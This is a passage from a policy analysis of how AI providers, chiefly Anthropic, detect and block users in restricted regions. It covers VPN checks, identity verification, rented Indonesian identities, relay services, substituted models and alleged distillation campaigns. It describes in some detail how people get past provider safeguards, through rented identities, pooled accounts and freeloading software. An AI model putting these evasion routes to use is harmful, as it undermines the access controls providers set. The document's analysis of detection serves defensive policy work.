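The 0.2% false-positive rate is also per connection, but providers ban accounts. If an honest customer connects 100 times in a month and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 18%. A provider therefore has to look for a pattern of flags on an account instead of acting on the first one.

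### Device settings, phone numbers and cards

A browser sends websites its time zone and preferred language. If a laptop is set to Shanghai time but its IP address is in Los Angeles, the user may be connecting through a relay. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic monitors time zones for this reason. But a user can change the time zone setting, and a permitted traveller may have left it on home time.

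Software installed on a customer's machine can collect more information than a website can, which makes it useful for enforcement but also more likely to damage customers' trust. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* describes reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained hidden code that could flag users who were in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called it a March experiment to stop account abuse. After the reports, Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool. Anthropic may not mind losing users it already bars, but permitted firms also dislike undisclosed checks in software that reads their code.

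Providers can also look at behaviour over time. In Kommersant's *Claude выпутывается из VPN* (2026), the Russian technology consultant Roman Dushkin gives the example of a user who appears in Europe, then an hour later in South-East Asia, and an hour after that in Latin America. Nobody travels that fast, so the user must be switching relays. He also claims that Anthropic's documents list Russian comments in code as a sign of a user's location. Language alone is weak evidence, since millions of Russian and Chinese speakers live in supported countries.

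TMTPost describes a user in mainland China who at first wrote to Claude only in English, to avoid attention, and later relaxed and switched to Chinese. Anthropic closed the account after more than a year because its system had classified the user as under 18.

Phone numbers and payment cards are harder to change than a device's clock. A phone number has a country code, and the provider can check that the customer controls the number by texting it a code. The first digits of a card identify the bank that issued it, and so the country. To get around these checks, an evader has to rely on a friend abroad or pay a seller for a foreign number or card.

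Still, people in China hold accounts using foreign phone numbers and cards, as WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes, although many say Anthropic suspended their accounts anyway. The checks also wrongly flag some permitted users, such as a Chinese student in Boston who still pays with a card from home. A relay service gets past all these checks because the provider sees only the reseller's address, device and card.

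### What a flag is worth

Many permitted users have a VPN because their employer requires one or they want privacy. Maghsoudlou and colleagues found that 2.6% of all traffic at a large European internet provider was related to the VPN servers on their list. Ramesh and colleagues cite research in which most VPN users said they used one for privacy and security. They also warn that their own method must not be the only signal for detecting abuse.

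This also means that a provider enforcing a location rule can have a far higher false positive rate than these studies report. In the studies, a false positive is a direct connection that the detector mistakes for a relayed one. A lawyer in Chicago on her firm's VPN therefore counts as a correct detection in the studies, but she is a false positive for the provider.

Even a check with a low error rate will wrongly flag many accounts when few users are breaking the rule. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 10 million accounts, people in a restricted country run 100,000 of them, and a check catches 90% of those.

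| Check | Restricted accounts flagged | Permitted accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% false positives | 90,000 | 198,000 | 31% |
| 0.1% false positives | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 2% false positives, plus a second sign | 54,000 | 5,940 | 90% |

More than two-thirds of the accounts the first check flags belong to permitted users, although the check sounds accurate. This happens because permitted accounts outnumber restricted ones 99 to 1. Ali and colleagues measured the same effect. In their test, 96% of flags were right when 5% of connections were relayed, but only 71% were right when they cut that share to 0.5%. The detector wrongly flagged 4 of 2,000 direct connections in both cases, but in the second there were only 10 relayed connections to find.

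Even a perfect VPN detector cannot reach the 0.1% in the second row if more than 0.1% of permitted users have a VPN. If 5% of the permitted accounts in the example use one, the detector would flag 495,000 permitted accounts. Even if it also caught all 100,000 restricted accounts, only about 17% of the accounts it flagged would be restricted.

The third row adds a second sign. Suppose the provider acts on a flagged account only if it also has a device set to the restricted country's time zone, and that 60% of the flagged restricted accounts and 3% of the flagged permitted ones have such a device. Nine in ten of the accounts the provider acts on are then restricted ones, but it catches 54,000 restricted accounts instead of 90,000.

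A second sign helps only if it reveals something the first did not. An address list and a delay test both detect relays, so the lawyer on her firm's VPN may fail both, and the provider would wrongly count the results as two independent pieces of evidence. A VPN address combined with a foreign time zone and a card from the restricted country is more convincing, because a work VPN explains only the address. But someone who recently emigrated might have all three, so a provider has to measure how often the signs occur together among customers it knows are permitted.

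A provider can also concentrate on groups where evasion is more common. If one in ten accounts in a group comes from a restricted country, about 83% of the accounts flagged there by the check with 2% false positives would be flagged correctly. New accounts with very heavy use might be such a group. It is hard for outsiders to know what share of all accounts comes from restricted countries. TMTPost reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found had broken its terms. That figure covers every kind of breach, and heavy users bring in more revenue per account, so the share of accounts breaking the location rule could be much lower.

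In the example, the first check's flags are right 31% of the time, which is enough to justify asking flagged users for documents but not banning them. If the provider bans everyone flagged, 198,000 permitted users lose their accounts. If it asks for proof first and nine in ten of those permitted users provide it, 19,800 lose their accounts. That is still a lot of people, and some evaders will pass with borrowed papers.

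Under Anthropic terms that took effect on 12 November, access from an unsupported region can lead to identity checks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). The provider could limit how much the account can be used while it waits for the user to respond.

### Lessons from sanctions and age checks

Online firms have faced a similar problem under US sanctions for years. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces the sanctions, can penalise a company for serving someone in a sanctioned country even if the company didn't mean to. In November 2022 the office announced a settlement with Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange that had checked where customers were when they opened an account but had not blocked trades by existing customers whose IP addresses appeared to be in Iran. BitPay, which processes cryptocurrency payments,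 settled in 2021 over its failure to screen location data it held about its merchants' buyers.

These firms could have caught many of the users with data they already had. The settlements therefore support checking location throughout the life of an account and acting on the results. They offer little guidance on how hard a firm must look for users who hide their location behind a relay. The comparison with AI providers is also limited, because much of a provider's list of unsupported countries reflects its own policy rather than sanctions law.

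Age checks on websites are a closer parallel to the problem of users disguising their location. A site that must check the ages of British visitors first has to decide who is in Britain, so a child can avoid the check by appearing to be in another country. When Britain's age checks for pornography took effect in July 2025, VPN apps rose to the top of Apple's British download chart. Some of the new users were presumably adults who could have passed the check but didn't want to show a pornography site their ID. A rise in VPN use after a restriction is therefore a poor measure of how many barred people are getting around it.

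Under the European Commission's guidelines on age checks, described in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), a method is ineffective if the minors concerned can easily bypass it. A method must work under real conditions as well as in a laboratory. If two methods work about equally well, a platform must choose the less intrusive one.

By the same standard, an address check might be enough against casual users of an AI model but not against an intelligence service. The rule about intrusiveness also gives a provider a reason to check addresses first and ask for documents only when other signs suggest the user is in a restricted country.

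### The Hong Kong bans of October 2026

The bans reported by Hong Kong users give some idea of how these checks work in practice. Inc. Russia (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Hong Kong users complained on X and Reddit on 1 October 2026 that their Claude accounts had been disabled after months of use through a VPN. CNews adds that Hong Kong users most often sign up through addresses in Singapore.

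Russian users reported the same thing. According to Inc. Russia, some had paid $200 a month and connected from one foreign address for more than a year. The notices offered an appeal, but Kommersant reports that appeals rarely succeed. The number of Russians who lost accounts is unclear, since Inc. Russia describes mass bans while CNews did not find a large number of complaints.

If the reports are accurate, Anthropic was not only checking for addresses that jump between continents, because an account that kept one address for a year would pass that test. It may have used lists of data-centre addresses, because some of the Russians connected through rented servers, or it may have combined several weaker signs. The notices referred to suspicious signals but gave too little detail to show which method was used.

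The reports also don't show that Anthropic's checks were inaccurate. People in Hong Kong and Russia were outside its supported regions, so it was right under its own terms to close their accounts, even those of customers who had paid for months. Its error rate depends on how often it suspended VPN users who were in supported countries. Anthropic could publish how many of these users it suspended and how many it reinstated on appeal, though the figures would not identify wrongly suspended users who did not appeal.

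## Checking who a user is

A location check often leaves a provider unsure, because a lawyer on her firm's VPN and a developer in Shanghai with a foreign IP address can look alike. The provider can then ask users to show who they are. Banks have long done this through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify a customer's identity and, for a firm, who owns or controls it. Checks on individuals range from entering a code sent to a phone to submitting a passport and a live selfie. The stronger checks are hard to fake, but a real person can pass one and then hand the account to someone else.

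### From phone number to live selfie

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | Someone controls the number | Who that person is |
| Payment card | The card's issuer accepted the payment | Whether the cardholder is the user |
| Photo of a government document | Someone has an image of the document | Whether its owner sent the image |
| Physical document with a live selfie | The document's owner took part in the check | Who uses the account afterwards |
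| Repeated selfie | The owner is still available | Who uses the account between checks |

When a user submits an identity document and a live selfie, software compares the two faces. It also checks for signs that the camera is pointed at a living person rather than a picture, so a stolen passport scan should not be enough to pass.

In May 2026, ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian's sequel to her 2025 guide, found that every control the American companies had added, from phone codes to live face checks, had led to a trade in ways around it. The checks may still be worth having, because a seller who must find a willing person for every account has higher costs than one who only needs phone numbers.

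### When to ask for a document

A provider that asks for identity documents at sign-up checks every account, including those that no location check would flag. But it also demands a passport from millions of people who have done nothing suspicious, and some of them will go to a competitor. Sign-up is also when account sellers can most easily pass a check, because they know when it will come and can have someone ready to pass it before the buyer takes over.

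If the provider asks for a document only when it suspects an account, far fewer people have to show one. In the earlier example of a provider with 10 million accounts, an address check with 2% false positives flagged 288,000 accounts, or about 3%. The request also comes at a time the seller can't predict, perhaps months after the person who opened the account has gone home. But the provider never checks an account that raises no flags.

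A provider can also require proof of identity only from users who want the most dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, so that someone who wants help with an essay doesn't have to send a passport. This suits a restriction meant to keep hacking tools from hostile states. It does little against distillation, because a laboratory can train its own model on ordinary answers about code or mathematics.

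A mixture of checks is probably best. Phone and card checks at sign-up are a small burden on honest users. Checking an identity document and a selfie makes sense when several signs point to a restricted country, or before the provider unlocks a dangerous capability. For dangerous capabilities, the provider should also ask for a known employer to vouch for the user, since a hostile state can afford to rent someone's identity.

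### What providers ask for

Anthropic uses a similar mixture. It began introducing identity checks in April 2026, according to EconoTimes. Its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, says users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet, reports that requests follow suspicious activity on an account and sometimes a spot check.

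To pass Anthropic's identity check, a user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. A contractor, Persona Identities, runs the check, which usually takes less than five minutes. Users who fail can try again.

On 22 June, PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to ask more of its users for identification. Ten days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign persons off its two newest models. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested that the company wanted the checks so it could bring those models back. It is doubtful that this was the original reason, because the checks had started in April and Anthropic's new privacy policy was dated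 8 June, four days before the order, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. A legal briefing on Mondaq had placed the privacy change during the models' shutdown.

Most of the changes to Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 12 November clarify existing rules, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who sends requests to Anthropic's models, including through cloud platforms and authorised resellers. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. The policy also forbids using another account to get round a ban, as UNN's *You can lose access for insulting Claude* (2026) notes. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that Anthropic also clarified its limits on unsupported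 regions and on certain firms based or controlled there. Unauthorised resale can lead to an identity check, according to EconoTimes.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) barred customers from sharing their login details or making their account available to anyone else, so renting out an account was already a breach. The terms also made customers responsible for everything done through their account.

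Soon after Anthropic introduced its identity policy, The Information reported that OpenAI barred customers in the same countries but didn't require ID verification. The co-founder of a Beijing start-up, who had just lost access to Claude Code, switched to OpenAI's coding service over a weekend. He didn't know whether he had lost his account because of Anthropic's new policy, but his case shows that one provider's check achieves little if a comparable model is available without one.

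It is less clear whether Google checks users' identities. A developer who had been getting round Anthropic's restrictions on China told the journalist Francis Cheng that he had recently added three accounts for Google's Gemini. Cheng doesn't mention an identity check for these accounts, which is weak evidence that Google didn't require one.

### Passing the check for someone else

In December 2026, Cheng reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Chinese resellers pay people in Indonesia to open Claude accounts. Anthropic serves Indonesia, so an Indonesian can pass the check with a genuine identity card. The buyer in China then uses the account.

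One group of sellers advertised a 1,500-kilometre motorcycle trip to find recruits. Cheng matched a shot in the group's video to a river bend in East Java and a photo to a restaurant in Sumatra, which suggests the sellers did travel there. HK01 (2026), a Hong Kong news site, reports that Indonesian outlets doubted whether the photos in circulation proved that any deals had been completed.

Cheng's interviews with recruits are better evidence. A 24-year-old woman answered an offer on X, and brokers in a group chat gave her an email address and a payment card. She opened an account, bought a subscription and earned 16,000 rupiah (about one dollar), which she said was 3% of her monthly income. A university student did one job and then recruited others, about 20 by her estimate. Each job paid 30,000 rupiah to the person who completed it and 20,000 to her, a total of about three dollars. Some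 of the cards didn't work, and a job ended if the recruit failed a face check. Neither woman knew who would use the accounts.

Buyers pay much more than this. Cheng found a shop that charged 80 dollars a month for Claude Pro, the basic paid plan, and 180 dollars for Max, the plan for heavy users, plus a one-time fee of 20 dollars for the identity check. On 8 November, the Indonesian publication Siberaman counted 28 listings from 16 sellers offering help with Claude's identity checks. Prices for those in stock started at 65 yuan, or roughly 10 dollars. HK01 found a Max account, opened by an Indonesian, on sale for 1,300 yuan on a Chinese forum. The seller guaranteed the first login but offered no guarantee against a ban.

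Russia has a similar trade, according to Life.ru (2026), citing the Telegram channel Baza. Middlemen there charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles for a check and recruit citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, some of them on building sites. In a passage quoted by Commsrisk, a site about telecoms fraud, Qian had already described agents who travelled to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people for such checks.

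Some of the brokers had previously arranged accounts on cryptocurrency exchanges, which also verify their customers. Cheng traces this trade to at least 2019, when an investor in Beijing paid 600 yuan (about $90) for another person's documents to qualify for a sale of new tokens on the exchange Binance. In 2021 a researcher described a group that offered freelancers $5 to $10 per successful check. By 2024 recruiters in Indonesian Facebook groups were offering 25,000 to 30,000 rupiah (less than $2) for an account on the exchange Bybit. A man working with the motorcycle group wrote that its local contacts had done Bybit checks in the same village the year before.

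Cheng calculates that the higher Indonesian offer was about 98% below the price in Beijing. This exaggerates the fall, because it compares the 600 yuan a buyer paid with the rupiah amounts offered to recruits, whose pay has barely changed since 2024. For AI providers, it matters more that several years of identity checks at the exchanges did not end the trade, and that recruiters were ready when Anthropic introduced its own checks.

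### What a rented account costs

The shop's prices for a Max account show how much a buyer loses when Anthropic closes the account. Suppose he pays 180 dollars at the start of each month and 20 dollars once for the check, and gets nothing back after a ban. The last column shows the effect of a check that costs ten times as much.

| The account lasts | Total paid | Cost per month of use | Cost per month if the check costs $200 |
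|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $200 | about $870 | about $1,650 |
| One month | $200 | $200 | $380 |
| Three months | $560 | $187 | $247 |
| Six months | $1,100 | $183 | $213 |

Making the check ten times as expensive adds only 16% to the cost of an account that lasts six months. Closing the account after a week makes each week of access almost five times as expensive, because the buyer loses the rest of the month's rent as well as the fee for the check. How long an account lasts therefore matters more than the price of the check. A more expensive check adds much more to the buyer's costs when accounts are short-lived, because the buyer has to pay for it again with each new account.

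The lifetimes in the table are invented. Cheng found no data on how long rented accounts last. One seller warned that an account could be banned immediately after the check, and that the rent would not be refunded. If a seller did refund the unused rent, the one-week account would cost the renter about $267 per month of use, and the seller would bear the rest of the loss.

Even 870 dollars a month may not deter a business. Xiaopai Liu, the developer who added the Gemini accounts, runs an AI image service with four employees and usually needs six or seven Max accounts. At the shop's prices, they would cost him 1,100 to 1,300 dollars a month if each lasted six months, and 5,200 to 6,100 dollars a month if each lasted a week. Liu said that some of the problems he gives Claude would be too hard for a programmer earning about 7,500 dollars a month, so he might still consider the accounts good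 value.

The interruptions may bother Liu more than the price. He has lost nearly 20 accounts, some of which he opened himself, and said he might spend the money on Gemini if he loses another. Buyers can't rely on the sellers either. Macheng Shen, a researcher, paid 1,250 yuan for a Max account but never got into it, because someone had already changed the password of the Google account that came with it.

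### Detecting a hand-over

Accounts opened this way leave some traces. The brokers supply the payment card, so the name on it may differ from the name on the identity card. The face check takes place in Indonesia, and heavy use for programming starts soon afterwards on a different device. These signs can all have an innocent explanation, such as an employer paying for a new member of staff, so the provider should treat them as a reason to repeat the check.

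A repeated selfie would show whether the person who opened the account is still available. If a provider asks for one every month and the seller charges another 20 dollars each time, the six-month account costs 200 dollars a month instead of 183, an increase that would deter few buyers. A short deadline would be more effective. A buyer in Beijing who has an hour to get a selfie from the woman in a Sumatran village who opened the account will often fail, unless the seller pays her to stay on call.

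But honest users who are asleep or travelling would miss the same deadline. If a million permitted users faced a monthly check and 0.5% failed because of a poor photo or a lost passport, 5,000 people a month would need help. Repeating the check only after a suspicious change would be fairer. Anthropic already checks some people twice. EconoTimes describes a user whom Anthropic approved on 31 October, then reviewed again and banned on 12 November.

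Binding an account to a device would make the account harder to sell. During the selfie check, the user's phone creates a secret key and stores it in a protected chip. The phone then uses the key to confirm each login, so a buyer who has only the password can't get in. Moving the account to a new phone requires another selfie. The seller would therefore have to send the phone along with the account, or keep the person who took the selfie available to approve logins. This would work less well for the API, because business customers run their software on servers, where no one is present to confirm a login by phone.

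A provider could also allow only one account per face. HK01 reports online jokes about village women with three Claude accounts each. The limit would force recruiters to find a new person after every ban. But to enforce it, the provider or its contractor would have to compare each new face with every earlier one. That requires a searchable database of faces, which is much more intrusive than comparing a selfie with one passport.

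### Bans after a Russian or Chinese passport

In late October 2026, Russian citizens complained online that Anthropic had closed their accounts immediately after they uploaded their passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a man living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a country Anthropic serves. Anthropic had charged him for another month two days before the ban. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar problems.

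A user in Georgia published a letter, attributed to Anthropic's security team, stating that automated systems had found many signals of violations and that staff had reviewed them. The letter didn't identify the violations. According to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), nobody has independently authenticated the letter. The article also found no verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans.

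Other reports suggest that Anthropic does not simply ban certain nationalities. Some people passed the check with Chinese passports, and UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentions others who passed with Russian driving licences. However, another user told EconoTimes that Anthropic accepted a Chinese passport but later withdrew access.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's help page lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban after verification. A Russian who signed up in Moscow and later moved to Auckland could apparently lose the account for this reason, even though New Zealand is a supported country. Anthropic may also treat a Russian passport as one of several signs that a user lives in Russia. This would fit Meduza's report that the bans reached people outside Russia who had no residence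 permit in another country.

If Anthropic uses passports to enforce its list of supported regions, they are a poor test. The list restricts people by where they are and doesn't mention citizenship, while a passport shows citizenship and not where its holder lives. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, so a recent immigrant without a local licence or identity card may have only a passport to show. Anthropic could wrongly close fewer accounts by first accepting a visa or a lease as proof of residence.

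Anthropic has confirmed that it verifies some users through Persona, and has published general reasons for bans. It had not commented on the Russian complaints when Meduza published them on 29 October. As of 12 November, it had not said how many checks it had run or how many accounts it had closed, so the number of people wrongly banned is unknown. The known cases come from a handful of people describing what happened to their own accounts. Some of the bans were probably correct, since one of the two main cases in The Insider's report seems to involve a man who was in Russia.

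A ban by nationality would do more harm than good even if it were easy to apply. It would block a Russian in New Zealand who honestly uploads his own passport, but miss an evader in Moscow, who can rent the identity of an Uzbek builder. The provider might then become suspicious of Uzbeks and Indonesians too, and honest users from the countries where recruiters work would face more checks because their neighbours had rented out their identities.

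### Privacy

Users also have reason to worry about what happens to the data they submit. According to Techzine, Anthropic may hold a scan of the ID, a photo or video of the user, and "facial geometry", the measurements of a face that software uses for matching. If this data leaks, users cannot change their faces as they would a password.

Anthropic has reduced some of the risk. Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems. Anthropic promises not to train its models on them or share them for marketing. Persona must delete them within time limits that Anthropic sets, though the help page doesn't give those limits.

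The help page is less consistent about how the data will be used. Anthropic first promises to use verification data only to confirm who someone is, but further down it allows Persona to use the data to improve its fraud prevention, and allows disclosure in response to valid legal process. A legal demand may be a remote risk for most people, but a dissident or a journalist could reasonably refuse to have a passport linked to an account full of private questions. They would lose access without breaking any rule, and a count of mistaken bans would not include them.

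The recruits are worse protected. Villagers who take part in the Indonesian trade may reveal their identity details not only to Persona but also to brokers, who have not promised to delete them. The account also stays in the villager's name, so if the stranger using it commits a crime with it, the police will find the villager's identity card on file.

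## Finding relay services and pooled accounts

A verified account can go to a single buyer or into a pool of accounts. The pool's operator spreads traffic across the accounts, replaces any that the provider bans, and sells access through a relay service. Each account may look like it belongs to an ordinary customer with a valid card and modest use, so a provider has to compare accounts to find the pool.

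### Suppliers, operators and customers

Chinese developers call relay services "transfer stations". Qian describes a trade in which hardly anyone handles every step. Some suppliers register or buy accounts in bulk, while others sell foreign phone numbers or payment cards. A few technicians study the AI providers' software to spot changes in its checks. The relay's operator buys these inputs and runs a server outside China. Customers pay in yuan and need neither a VPN nor a foreign card. They include individual developers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers who buy access wholesale.

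This division of labour makes the trade hard to shut down. If a provider bans all of an operator's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. But a supplier who sells to several operators probably leaves the same traces in each of their pools, so a provider that identifies that supplier's cards may find more than one relay.

Relays also have to advertise, and public lists rank the prominent ones by price and reliability, so a provider can find them and become a customer. It could send a request containing a unique phrase through a relay, then search its own logs for the account that delivered it. If the relay picks at random from 20,000 accounts, a thousand such requests would expose about 975 of them, and the provider could then look for other accounts that share their payment cards or network addresses. If a test request never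 appears in the logs, the relay may have answered it with another company's model or sent it through a cloud platform whose records the provider doesn't hold.

Relays generally break Chinese rules as well, because China requires AI services to register and undergo a security assessment. Qian reports that most small operators escape punishment and that the risk of punishment grows with the size of the business. She doesn't think Beijing is especially motivated to stop developers from using American models.

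### A tenth of the official price

Relays usually charge 1 yuan (about 14 cents) for tokens that cost a dollar from the provider. Qian puts the usual discount at 70% to 90% and mentions prices as low as 5% of the provider's. She relies partly on public discussions and informal conversations, and the evidence for the various explanations of these low prices is uneven.

| Source of the discount | How it lowers the price | Evidence |
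|---|---|---|
| Shared subscriptions | Several customers use one flat-rate plan | Accounts from the trade; no count |
| Free credits and special discounts | The operator opens many accounts to collect sign-up credit, or resells student and company discounts | Accounts from the trade; Anthropic also reports fraud in its special programmes |
| Payment fraud | Accounts bought with stolen cards cost the operator almost nothing | Asserted; share unknown |
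| Substituted models | A cheaper model answers under an expensive one's name | Tests at a small number of relays |
| Extra tokens | The relay counts more text than the customer sent, so a low price per token hides a larger bill | Measurements at five relays; charge confirmed at one |
| Sale of logs | The operator sells customers' requests and answers as training data | Asserted by developers; no confirmed sale |

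Shared subscriptions could explain much of the discount. Anthropic's Max plan costs $200 a month and allows use that would cost far more at the per-token price. If a fully used plan provides $2,000 worth of answers, an operator who shares it among several customers breaks even at 10% of the official price. If Anthropic closes the account halfway through the month, he gets only $1,000 worth and has to charge 20% to break even. He can bring that back down to about 10% by answering half of his customers' requests with a model that costs him almost nothing.

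Qian argues that operators can charge prices of 5% to 10% only if they also profit from the logs. But the example shows that a large enough gap between subscription and token prices could pay for the discount by itself. The $2,000 is invented, and the real figure depends on how heavily a pool can use a plan before the provider notices.

Free credit is worth much less to an operator than a shared subscription. A new API account comes with $5, so an operator needs 40 accounts to collect $200. An operator who has to pay $10 to get each account through an identity check loses money on every one. A check at sign-up could therefore end this source of cheap access while barely affecting shared subscriptions.

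The allegation about logs matters most for distillation. Every request and answer passes through the relay operator's server. When the customer is using a programming tool, the logs can include long chains of reasoning and code that a person has checked, which is good material for training a model. Several Chinese developers have claimed that operators use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian treats systematic sales of logs as unverified. She points to collections of Claude's reasoning on a public website, with no clear source, but someone other than a relay operator could have produced them.

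If operators do sell logs, a laboratory could get its training data without sending the provider any requests. The provider would see only thousands of programmers doing real work, and no analysis of that traffic would reveal the laboratory.

### What relay customers receive

Relay customers can't see which model answered them. To find out, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, first searched papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 of which had used at least one relay. In a wider search for the same web addresses, they found 17 relays, which they call "shadow APIs", used in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some of the models are restricted. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the team finished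 writing.

The team then tested three popular relays in depth. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API but about 37% through the relays. The team measured the low score at only these three relays, though Qian describes it as the result of an audit of 17.

A low score can also result from altered instructions or settings. The team therefore used a fingerprint test, which sends selected questions and compares the answers with those typical of known models. The three relays each offered eight models, and 11 of these 24 offerings failed the test. A failure is strong evidence of substitution, though it can't prove which model was running.

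Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss, then asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API. Of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, seven gave significantly different results for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. A gap at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if price made no difference, so the link between low prices and model substitution is plausible but unproven.

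The worst relay got 41% of the Opus 5 questions right, counting refusals as wrong, compared with 100% for the official service. But a relay that passes the test may still be substituting models. In a simulation where a cheaper model replaced Astra for a quarter of the requests, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. Repeat measurements 11 to 18 days later added or removed a flag for seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model.

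Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The team could check account balances at six relays and confirmed that one charged for the extra tokens. Customers may therefore save much less than the low advertised price per token suggests.

These relays differ from the ones Qian describes. Wu and colleagues tested only English-language services from the United States that accepted a credit card or PayPal, and they counted any price below 95% of the official price as low. A Chinese relay that charges a tenth of the official price has a stronger motive to substitute another model, but the study doesn't show how often such relays do so.

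When a relay service substitutes a weaker model, it partly helps whoever imposed the restriction, because the customer has not reached the restricted model. A laboratory that trains on the answers would also be copying the wrong model, though it can probably detect the substitution more easily than a student can, since it has the staff to test for it.

Software for pooling accounts is freely available. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn free chat websites and apps into an API for other programs. Developers created 93% of them in 2026. The projects drew on 64 services. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's free chat sites were among the most common sources, so Chinese providers have the same problem. The researchers traced 1,588 routes from these projects to a model, 304 of which could select or rotate accounts.

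The study excludes paid subscriptions and developer APIs, so it doesn't measure the main supply of the relays Qian describes. It does suggest one defence, which is for a provider to change the format of the requests its own website or app sends. About 83% of the routes imitate those requests, and many projects share code, so a change would probably break many projects at once, at least until their developers update them.

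### The campaigns that Anthropic alleged

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using relays to copy Claude's abilities. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, across about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | What it allegedly wanted | How Anthropic says it identified the laboratory |
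|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis and computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

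MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%, but even a small number can be valuable. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gives a student model worked examples to imitate. It also had Claude grade answers against criteria. A laboratory can use such grades as rewards when it trains its own model by trial and error.

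Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. But it published totals, descriptions and one approximate prompt without the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic also competes with the accused firms, and it defended chip export controls in the same post. It argued that the laboratories' rapid progress depended in significant part on copied abilities, but gave no measurement of how much the answers had improved any model.

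Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a normal way for laboratories to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the likelihood that the copies lack its safeguards. It says a copy without those safeguards could help with weapons or hacking where the original would refuse.

Qian criticises the charge for a different reason. She thinks Anthropic and the White House wrongly describe relays as designed by a few laboratories for extraction, when a far larger market of students, professors, hobbyists and firms uses them. Anthropic's own evidence partly supports her. The company reports that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The size of a pool is therefore a poor guide to how much of its traffic comes from a laboratory.

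Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that a senior White House official accused Moonshot in July of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3. Because of the shutdown in June, Fable 5 had been on general release for at most about 25 days by then, so any copying through ordinary accounts must have been quick. Johnson adds that who owns the data in AI systems is a fraught question.

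Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two Republican House committee chairmen repeated the general charge in November, claiming that federal investigations had found Chinese developers using relay networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers. The chairmen also examined American firms that use Chinese models, including Anysphere, which built the main model for its Cursor programming tool on a model from Moonshot.

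### Comparing accounts

Sixteen million exchanges divided among 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, or 22 a day over a month. A programmer with an AI coding tool can easily exceed that, so a limit low enough to catch the average account would also catch many honest customers.

Use varied widely around that average. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so each made more than 3,400 exchanges on average. The other 23,000 or more accounts averaged about 570 each. Even 3,400 exchanges in a month is only about 113 a day, so Moonshot's accounts may not have stood out individually either.

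A group of linked accounts is easier to recognise than a single one, because unrelated customers rarely behave alike in several ways at once. Suppose one ordinary account in 10,000 sends a request based on a particular template on a given day. A random group of 300 accounts would contain an average of 0.03 accounts that did so. If 50 of 300 accounts that share a payment method send such a request that day, coincidence is not a believable explanation.

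But the connection between accounts may have an innocent explanation. Three hundred students on a course might share a university's network and billing, copy the same template from their lecturer and start within a minute of each other. The calculation shows that the accounts are connected, but the provider still has to find out why.

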